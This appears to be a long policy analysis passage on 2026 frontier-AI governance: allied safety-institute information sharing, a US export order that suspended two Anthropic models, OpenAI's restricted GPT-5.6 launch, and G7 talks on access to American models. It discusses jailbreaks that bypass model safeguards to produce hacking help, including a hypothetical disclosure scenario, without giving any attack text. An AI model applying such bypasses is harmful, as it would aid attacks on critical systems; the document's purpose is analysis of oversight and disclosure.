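- share more information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", and exchange lessons on making their societies more resilient;
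- hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, what risks are emerging and how to evaluate them, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

Britain and Canada can use Five Eyes channels to discuss findings that are too sensitive for the network. But the United States also belongs to Five Eyes, and most of the models in question are American. Although Britain and Canada could restrict a report to themselves, they would generally be using a system built for sharing with Washington. That is useful if the Americans need to know about a flaw, but less so if British and Canadian officials want to discuss whether an American warning is exaggerated.

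Canada probably has more to gain than Britain from exchanging findings, because UK AISI has more experience of testing American models before release. Britain gains access to Canadian researchers and a second team that can check its results. A Canadian researcher who spent six months at UK AISI would also learn things that never make it into a report, such as which tests break easily.

Coordinated evaluations would improve precision only a little at first. If two institutes each ran UK AISI's 32-step network attack ten times on the same model and each saw three successes, combining the runs would narrow the range for the true success rate from about 11–60% to about 15–52%, which is still very wide. The larger benefit would be a second team with its own equipment, because a bug in the London team's setup would be less likely to affect the runs in Ottawa.

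Britain and Canada promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They announced no budget, deadline or minimum amount of information to share, and did not say whether Canada would receive British findings on unreleased models.

### What ministers have agreed since September

On 18 September 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of what the Cabinet Office called "like-minded ministers" to strengthen cooperation on AI safety. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* described them as G20 ministers. The descriptions are hard to reconcile if the whole G20 was invited, since it includes China and Russia. Neither account named the participants or mentioned an agreement.

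At the time of the meeting, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was suggesting an AI body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Four days later Solomon said he had discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. The board would evaluate models before release. It could also give Japan, France and other allies outside Five Eyes a regular place to receive findings, if governments were willing to share them with the board.

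*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Carney was one of 20 signatories to a statement asking UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reached certain capabilities. On the same day, President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. An international board without the United States could still test models on sale to the public, but it would depend on American companies for access to their unreleased models.

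American representatives joined the G7's digital ministers for an online meeting on 20 October. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported that ministers discussed how to share information and respond quickly to cyberattacks involving advanced AI. The chair's statement was more cautious, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. In it, the chair recognised the need for a coordinated way to share information on risks and incidents, but treated a new high-level group as only one option.

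The practical case for that group is that the G7 already has four channels that might handle an AI incident, divided among digital officials, cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries. If a model helped criminals break into a bank, finance officials might hear about it well before the people responsible for hospitals. The finance ministers agreed that month to hold joint exercises for AI-driven cyberattacks, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. These exercises may show how well warnings travel within the financial authorities, but they would have to include officials from the other three channels to test how well warnings travel between all four.

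The most concrete promise came in Paris on 9 November. According to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them. They also promised alert systems and work on a common classification of serious incidents. Nine governments signed, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, but the United States did not.

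Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the nine companies that signed, and the developers of frontier models promised to disclose their models' known risks. Allies might therefore learn something from American companies that Washington had not told them. The weak point is the term "non-sensitive", because a serious unfixed flaw will almost always be sensitive. The signatories also set no date for opening the repository.

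### One flaw and who learns of it

Suppose Larkfield, an imaginary American developer, gives UK AISI access to its model Heron a month before release. On Monday a British tester discovers that one paragraph of text makes Heron write working hacking tools in nine out of ten attempts. By Wednesday she has found that the same paragraph works on two other companies' models, both already on sale.

UK AISI tells all three developers first and gives them the exact text, because they cannot fix the flaw without it. It then calls the Canadian institute to describe the kind of bypass, and sends the text once Larkfield agrees. The Canadians try it on Cohere's models and report back. Perhaps 30 people now know about the flaw, all in Britain, Canada or the companies.

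UK AISI writes a note advising network members to test for bypasses of this kind. The note leaves out the text and the models' names. The Kenyan office can improve its own tests, but a bank in Nairobi that uses one of the vulnerable models does not know that it should restrict the model.

Meanwhile, UK AISI has told the NCSC, which asks its colleagues at GCHQ whether anyone is already using the bypass. They have an intercepted message showing that a hostile state is. GCHQ sends a classified report through Five Eyes channels with the text of the bypass and the evidence. The NSA can now warn American agencies, but it also has a bypass that it might want to use itself.

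| Who needs to know | Agreement between institutes | International network | Five Eyes channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian institute | The type of bypass, then the exact text | General advice | Full report, but only for cleared staff who need it |
| French institute | Nothing, unless its own agreement with Britain covers it | General advice | Nothing, unless Britain releases a separate warning |
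| New Zealand's cyber agency | Nothing | Nothing until members publish the advice | Full report |
| University researcher | Nothing until the institutes publish | General advice, if published | Nothing |

The Canadian tester who tried the bypass on Cohere's models may be unable to read the intelligence report. She knows how the flaw works but not that a hostile state is exploiting it, so she may not realise that her results are needed that afternoon.

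GCHQ could reach more people by writing a short version of its report that leaves out the intercepted message and the text of the bypass. Intelligence agencies often do this when they need to warn someone who cannot see the full report. GCHQ might tell France, Japan and Kenya that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the two models already on sale, and advise them to restrict those models until the developers have fixed it. They would get the warning in time to act, but without the evidence behind it. A French hospital director would have to decide whether to switch off a system that doctors were using, with only the British government's word to go on.

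## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

Within three days of Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026, the US government learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter about exports. That night, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans.

### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws, and the government learned of their report.

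The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company, until further notice, to have a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered transfers to Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

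Two weeks of negotiation followed. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

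The more dangerous model therefore came back first. Mythos 5 has no cyber safeguards, but the government knew who would be using it.

Sources give different durations because they use different end dates. The order was in force for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, which is the figure Spencer Fane uses. The public had to wait until 1 July, 19 days after the order took effect.

### How one letter could require a licence

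The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), control exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Normally an exporter checks its product, customer and destination against published rules. But BIS can also privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment going to China, as Just Security noted, but using one on a particular frontier model was new.

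Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

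The letter also covered deemed exports. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If an engineer in Seattle shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian colleague, that counts as an export to Canada. Permanent residents are not foreign persons under this rule, so a Canadian with a green card could in principle have kept using Fable 5.

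Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A credit card or an American internet address does not show citizenship. Many people also reach a model through another company's software, a problem that Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* raised with businesses. If a bank in Boston had built Fable 5 into a tool for its programmers, Anthropic would see the bank's account, but not that the person typing the request was an Indian engineer on a temporary visa. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the only safe way to comply that Friday evening was to cut off access for everyone.

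The order's legality is doubtful. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, and Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the BIS website. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which would be odd if BIS already had that power.

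The government's best legal argument is probably that a rival can copy a model from its answers, a process called distillation, so giving access comes close to handing over the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, compared this with object code, the form of a program that computers run. Engineers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the human-readable source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By that logic, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat an export either. The comparison is weaker if distillation is much more than a theoretical possibility, and American agencies warned in September about distillation on an industrial scale. But even if the distillation argument succeeded, it would not explain why a rule about military intelligence in countries like China and Russia should apply to civilians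 in Britain.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. American courts usually decline to rule on an order that is no longer in force, so the legal question may stay open until the government sends another such letter.

### How a published rule on chips differs

American controls on AI chips work in a more familiar way. Since October 2022, companies have typically needed a licence to sell China any chips that meet specified technical thresholds, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). In November 2026, BIS added a rule on foreign data centres that rent out the computing power of such chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the rule's terms.

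| | Letter of 12 June | Chip rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could read it | Anthropic, until Bloomberg published it on 16 June | Everyone |
| Who had to obey | One company | Any company supplying or transferring the covered chips |
| What triggers it | Being one of two named models | Giving a restricted company access to more than 12 million units of processing performance |
| Who loses access without a licence | Every foreign person in the world | Companies based in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or other listed countries |
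| Chance to comment | None | 60 days, although the rule takes effect first |

A data centre operator can add up the performance of its chips to work out whether the rule applies. Anthropic could not have made a similar check before launching Fable 5, because there was no published threshold for a model's hacking ability or the strength of its safeguards.

The chip rule also lets BIS notify individual companies, so BIS can still send private letters after publishing a rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the chip rule removed a Biden-era control on model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model. The administration had already said it would not enforce that control. The government removed this published control five months after it had used a private letter to control access to a model.

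As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggested that once BIS had identified the technical features that worried it, it could publish them in a temporary category of its control list. Every developer would then know whether the controls covered its models.

### The government's case

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not include the evidence behind this fear, but the fear is reasonable. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in Singapore, get around the safeguards and search the software of American power companies for flaws. A ban on Chinese customers alone would not stop him. By the time Anthropic noticed, he would already have found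 the flaws. The best reason for acting fast on incomplete evidence is that the government can lift a mistaken order but cannot take back what he has learned.

Officials also said that Anthropic had left them little choice. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in its response to the warning. Bove cited a Politico report that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

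Anthropic's own publicity helped the government's case. The company said in April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, then sold the public a model with the same abilities behind filters. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said a company should expect a government to believe it if it keeps describing its product as a munition.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and not, as press reports about Amazon's chief executive had implied, on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said a letter of this kind did not need their approval.

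That is too little process for a decision of this size. Four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind it, in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also offered to attend a classified briefing, where an official who had good answers could have given the sensitive ones.

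### Does a narrow bypass justify a recall?

Anthropic responded on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that it had received only verbal evidence, that the bypass was narrow, and that other public models could produce the same results without any bypass. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

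Anthropic later tested its claim about other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5 had. Every model tested could match the most serious result in the Amazon report, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. The company ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but anyone with the report and a few subscriptions could repeat them, so fabricating the results would have been risky.

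If the tests are right, the bypass alone did not justify a recall, because switching off Fable 5 does not stop an attacker who can get the same help from a weaker model that is still on sale.

Officials could answer that they were worried about the next bypass. If Amazon found a small gap within three days, Chinese intelligence might soon find a large one. But one small gap is poor evidence of a large one, because people find small gaps in strong safeguards as well as weak ones, and Anthropic had warned at launch that they would. The testing before launch is better evidence. Testers, including the US government and UK AISI, spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills, though this doesn't prove that a patient foreign state would fail.

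Kessler named CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that assesses such risks. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If both accounts are accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness prompted the order. They may have reached that view only after 12 June. In that case, a few days' pause to let them check the Amazon report would have been much easier to defend than an open-ended ban.

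The bypass also cannot explain the order on Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards to bypass. Anthropic protected the model by choosing which customers could use it, and no public evidence suggests that any of them had misused it.

### Would the same standard stop every release?

Anthropic argued that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to everyone. Whether that is true depends on the standard, which the letter did not specify.

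If any bypass is enough for a recall, Anthropic is right, because no developer knows how to prevent every bypass. But officials may have meant any bypass of a model as capable as Mythos. That standard would exempt older models, as the order did, but it would still cover nearly every new frontier model, since each company's best model will eventually match Mythos. On that reading, Anthropic exaggerated, but not about the models that matter most to the companies.

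The government did not hold to either standard. It let Fable 5 return with a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, although Anthropic said openly that it expected people to find other methods. The classifier also raised more false alarms on routine coding. Judging by the outcome, a developer has to fix the gap that someone has found and promise to cooperate. Companies can accept that requirement, but on 12 June nobody outside the government could have known what it was.

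Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. The draft criteria are how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. A common scale would give officials and companies a basis for justifying or contesting government action, though it would be more credible if the companies were not writing it themselves.

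### Was the order political leverage?

Within hours of the order, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw it as another attempt to punish Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use, and David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, had called it "woke" and "leftist". The order covered only one company, went well beyond the countries named in the rule it cited, and skipped the review that a licence application would get. It also came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when an open quarrel with the government was especially damaging.

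There is a fair amount of evidence on the other side. The complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, which had no obvious reason to want its models banned. Two weeks later the administration restricted OpenAI too, without any comparable quarrel. Sacks himself said that the problem should be easy to resolve, and it was over in 18 days. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its release. Officials who wanted to hurt the company could have objected then. (The approval, if it happened, is also hard to reconcile with the alarm three days later.)

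The court rulings on the Pentagon dispute don't settle the matter. The California judge found retaliation, but the appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Both cases were about the Defense Department, while Lutnick runs the Commerce Department.

The most likely explanation for the order is real alarm, made worse by months of distrust. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser and now a critic, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" or extreme hawkishness. No public document shows a political motive. But the order gave the government leverage whatever its motive, because Anthropic had to negotiate to get its products back.

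### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 30 June tied the withdrawal to commitments by the company. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, listed them. Anthropic agreed to:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the US government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

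Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Reuters).

Anthropic says it was already doing what the first and third commitments describe. The second extends the settlement to every model Anthropic makes from now on, whereas the June order covered only two. None of the reported terms includes a test for whether the company has complied, so Commerce can decide that for itself.

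Anthropic published a longer list of promises the same day. It said it would give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant bypasses, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It presented these promises as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation. That is accurate but incomplete, because Anthropic had never before made such an offer on the day its product came off a banned list.

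The withdrawal ended the licence requirement for everyone, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

### GPT-5.6 and the force of a voluntary system

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, those of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The company never received an order, but this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

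OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the launch. It did not expect the government to approve customers one by one, or to limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

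OpenAI's restricted launch took place on 26 June, the day that more than 100 organisations got permission to use Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI had cooperated from the start, yet it was allowed about a fifth as many customers as Anthropic, which was under an export order. But OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product from existing users, and the administration approved a broad release within two weeks.

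OpenAI could legally have refused, and so can any developer invited to take part in the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the process set out in the order.

A recall can disrupt a company more than a longer review. The government can have a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, but a company can plan around that review. A recall breaks products that customers have already built on the model. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and on 12 June nobody at Anthropic knew that the recall would be that short. The threat of a recall also works if the order behind it is unlawful, because a company with 90 minutes to comply cannot wait for a judge.

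However, Anthropic says it worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and it still got the letter. Developers have less reason to accept the delay if cooperating doesn't protect them. Officials would get more out of voluntary reviews if they promised not to reverse an approval without new evidence and said what kind of evidence would count.

### Has the government used the power again?

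No second export order on a model appears to have become public by early December 2026. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, from 28 October, and Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis written for Congress that month, mention only the June order. Because these orders are sent as private letters, a narrow one, such as a bar on a single foreign customer, could go unnoticed, but a second shutdown of a popular model would be noticed.

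The quiet may mean that companies are cooperating because of what happened in June, or that officials have not seen another model that alarmed them as much. Kessler's answer suggests that BIS would be happy with the first explanation.

Congress has considered replacing the letter with a law. House members proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, and in September a bipartisan group of senators debated a power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court. Neither proposal had passed when Congress left for its pre-election break. In October, Anthropic told California's governor that a government should be able to ask a court to block a model if it finds a serious risk. This need not take weeks, because courts can issue emergency orders quickly. If officials had gone to court in June, they would have had to show a judge the evidence they had given Anthropic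 only orally.

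## How G7 governments negotiated access to American models

The G7 leaders arrived at Evian on 15 June 2026, three days after the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to unnamed diplomats, several delegations used the opening dinner to ask the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, for a way around the order. The idea raised at the dinner was a trusted partners scheme that would exempt selected allied countries or companies from American limits. Lutnick withdrew the order two weeks later, and the G7 does not appear to have adopted the scheme.

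### Who had Mythos between April and July

Anthropic announced the first members of Project Glasswing, roughly 50 organisations, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) said that these members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The new group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

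Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Some may still have been waiting when the export order arrived ten days later, so the figure of "150 organisations in 15 countries" may include some that had been invited but did not yet have access.

Anthropic did not name the countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a list from the Financial Times, which got it from one unnamed person, that includes Germany, France, Italy, Canada and Japan. Access went to organisations in these countries, not necessarily to their governments, so a German water company could be searching its own software with Mythos while officials in Berlin had no copy to test.

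| Who | Model | When | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 Glasswing partners, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase | Mythos Preview | From 7 April | Anthropic |
| UK AISI | Mythos Preview, for testing | Results published in April and May | UK AISI |
| About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview, after security checks | Announced 2 June | Anthropic |
| A small number of Glasswing partners | Mythos 5 | 9 to 12 June | Anthropic |
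| More than 100 American companies and federal agencies | Mythos 5 | From 26 June | Lutnick's letter, as reported by Axios |
| NSA and CISA | Mythos, for testing | By early July; no official start date | Politico, relayed by Stanciuc |
| Glasswing's foreign partners | Mythos 5 not yet restored | 30 June | Anthropic |
| EU institutions | No access reported | Still asking in mid-June | Reuters |

Britain was in a better position than its neighbours because UK AISI could measure how well the model attacks a network. But this access did not allow British hospitals to use the model to look for security flaws in their own systems.

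The export order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not the older Mythos Preview, so in principle a foreign partner could have kept using the older model. Press reports from Evian mostly referred only to "Mythos", so it is hard to tell which version the allies were asking for.

### What the leaders signed

President Macron listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously, on subjects from cancer to migrant smuggling. None was devoted to frontier AI. The models appear in one paragraph of the statement on economic growth, in which the G7 leaders made three requests:

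- Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks arising from artificial intelligence", including in finance.
- The G7's group of cyber experts should share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate".
- Cybersecurity agencies should talk more with the relevant bodies in existing G7 groups.

The leaders did not mention access to American models. Their statement called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but in a passage about energy. They also wanted to reduce "excessive dependencies", which a French official could quote against the June order, and to address "the risk of technology leakage", which an American official could quote in its defence.

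Macron described a more ambitious outcome at his closing press conference. According to the official English transcript, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (Macron, 2026), the leaders had agreed to work on a platform where democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about the security risks. Ministers would finalise the work in September. The growth statement doesn't mention this platform, so the report of an agreement rests on Macron's account. As he described it, the platform was for standards and information, and would not have given anyone access to a model.

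The G7 Research Group (2026), based at the University of Toronto, judged that the digital commitments made at Evian were few but substantive. On frontier models, that judgment seems generous. For the first time, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed access with G7 leaders in a working session, but the written result was a request for more meetings.

### What diplomats said about the dinner

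The Financial Times first reported the trusted partners scheme, followed by Reuters, whose report appeared in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Reuters cited three unnamed diplomatic sources. One said that several delegations had raised wider access with American representatives, mainly Lutnick, on the sidelines of Monday's dinner. A second said the partners could be countries or companies. The third, quoted in The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, said no statement on the matter was expected. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* also described the conversation with Lutnick, citing people familiar with it, who may be the same sources Reuters used.

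The account is plausible, and the third source's prediction came true the next day. But there is no public draft, and no American official confirmed that Lutnick had agreed to anything. A White House official said only that there was "an open line of communication with our allies" and that the administration remained committed to addressing its security concerns about Anthropic's model. The scheme was only a proposal, since the American side never publicly accepted it, though Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) calls it a compromise between American restrictions and European demands.

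The choice between countries and companies as trusted partners would have mattered a great deal. If France were a partner, and every French citizen and every firm registered in France could use Mythos 5, a front company in Lyon could use it too, and Washington would have to rely on the French authorities to catch it. If the partner were instead one French electricity company, American officials could inspect its security, approve it and remove it later. That would be much safer for Washington, but a government that wanted to test the model itself would have to apply alongside its own utilities, and the United States would choose which French companies were well defended.

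The company version was also easier to carry out, because Lutnick could have quickly added European names to his 26 June list of approved organisations.

### What each side wanted

The US government said it feared that American models would be diverted to Chinese or Russian military intelligence. This could happen even through an ally that shared the fear. For example, a spy who stole a Dutch engineer's password could use the same model as the engineer. Each new partner also adds staff, suppliers and computers to protect.

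This is a stronger argument for strict security checks than for a rule based on nationality. An American company with poor password security is a greater risk than a careful Japanese one. Lutnick more or less conceded this when he restored access for foreign employees of approved American organisations.

According to a Reuters report in Japan Today, Macron said that wider access was in Washington's interest because nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. He agreed with the Americans that frontier models must not reach authoritarian regimes, but said "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". According to Al Majalla, he also argued that allies needed these models to protect energy, water, communications and health networks.

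"Nobody" was an exaggeration, because European companies had few equally good models to buy, and customers will accept some risk of losing a much better product. Macron's argument was about how large that risk was and who faced it.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, pointed to the risks that allies share. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she told the leaders and company heads at the lunch on 17 June. JPMorganChase had been able to search its code with Mythos since April, while no European bank had the model by mid-June, according to The Straits Times. If criminals stopped a large German bank from making payments, the American banks waiting for the money would be affected even if their own code were secure.

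Von der Leyen's argument was the most likely to persuade an American official, because it asked for no favours. But interconnected finance mainly supports giving Mythos to large banks and the companies they depend on. It is a less obvious reason to let the EU study the model's implications, which the EU also wanted to do. Von der Leyen also offered something in return. According to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), she spoke of the "complementary strengths" of American frontier models and a growing European industry of innovators. Five days after the order, she also tactfully praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly.

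At the lunch, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He wanted democratic governments to make the rules and called for an "international forum" to draw up guardrails, according to Newsday (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a coalition led by the United States, which Canada welcomed, as Constantin reported.

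All three were right that a company should not make the final decision about a model like Mythos, but they also had an interest in the outcome, since one set of rules agreed among allies would be easier for them to follow than a series of letters from one department. Altman also left open the hardest question, which is who decides when democratic governments disagree. The governments at that meeting disagreed about who should have the models, and only one of them could enforce its view. Nine days later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at that government's request.

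### Why the power to withdraw a model wears out

The United States benefits from sharing access to its models with allies. Its companies sell more, and the allied networks that American banks and military bases depend on become harder to break into. A flaw that a Japanese telecoms company finds in widely used software can lead to a patch for American users too. Allies who depend on American models also have a reason to help keep China from obtaining them.

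By giving allies access to American models, Washington risks theft and copying and gives up some of its advantage. If allies find and report more flaws, the NSA has fewer left to exploit. Refusing access also leaves Washington with something to trade later.

In June, allies had little to offer in return for access to American models. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in the last week of the month, while the White House was still limiting their access to frontier models. Pax Silica, launched in 2025, is an American-led group that tries to secure the supplies needed for AI, such as critical minerals. Axios concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners only in some cases.

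Europe has one very strong source of leverage over the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so American AI depends on Europe as well. But a European ban on exporting those machines would stop the production of chips that Europe also needs, and would start a much bigger dispute than the one over Mythos. The leverage is therefore mostly useful as a reminder to the United States that it depends on Europe.

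Customers may choose a weaker model if they think the risk of losing access to an American one is high enough. Suppose a European power company would gain €10 million a year from an American model, and €6 million from a weaker one that no foreign government can withdraw. A sudden cut-off would cost it €20 million in broken tools and hurried repairs. If the chance of a cut-off in a given year is *p*, the American model is worth €(10 − 20*p*) million a year on average, so the company does better with the weaker model once *p* is above 20%.

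A translation agency with the same gains might lose only €5 million in a cut-off, so it should stay with the American model unless *p* is above 80%. These figures are invented, but in general the customers with the most to lose from an interruption leave first. They include power companies, hospitals and banks, the kind of organisation Anthropic was recruiting for Glasswing because an attack on them would hurt so many people.

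The weaker model also improves if people invest in it. If it becomes worth €9 million a year to the power company, a 5% chance of a cut-off is enough for the company to switch. Washington therefore has the most leverage before it withdraws any model. Each withdrawal leads more customers to pay for an alternative, so the next one hurts them less.

The June order was an especially poor use of that leverage because it was not aimed at the allies. Threatening to cut off an ally unless it tightens security gives it a reason to do so. But Japan and Germany lost access on 12 June over a dispute between the Commerce Department and Anthropic, and they could have done nothing to prevent it. The only sensible response to such a risk is to prepare for a loss of access.

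*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative seven months before the Evian summit, described a dilemma for mid-sized countries. A country that adopts American or Chinese systems becomes dependent on suppliers that can restrict the service, hold back their best models or demand bad terms. If it limits its use of those systems to stay independent, it may fall behind economically and militarily. The paper proposed that such countries combine their resources and build advanced AI together, since several of them have substantial talent and computing power.

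### Could Europe do without the American models?

The best-known European candidates are Mistral, a French company that makes general-purpose language models, and Helsing, a German company that makes military AI and drones. In February 2025 they announced plans to develop defence AI together, including models that combine vision and language to help people and machines act on a battlefield.

Helsing's work could reduce European armies' dependence on American suppliers of military software, but it would do little for a bank that wants to search its payment system for flaws. Mistral is closer to a substitute, because a general model that writes good code can also look for mistakes in it. Mistral has published the weights of many of its models, so a French ministry can run them on its own computers and no foreign official can switch them off. But the models that UK AISI reported as completing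 its 32-step network attack by May 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI. A European ministry that needed that level of skill in June could not buy it from a European supplier.

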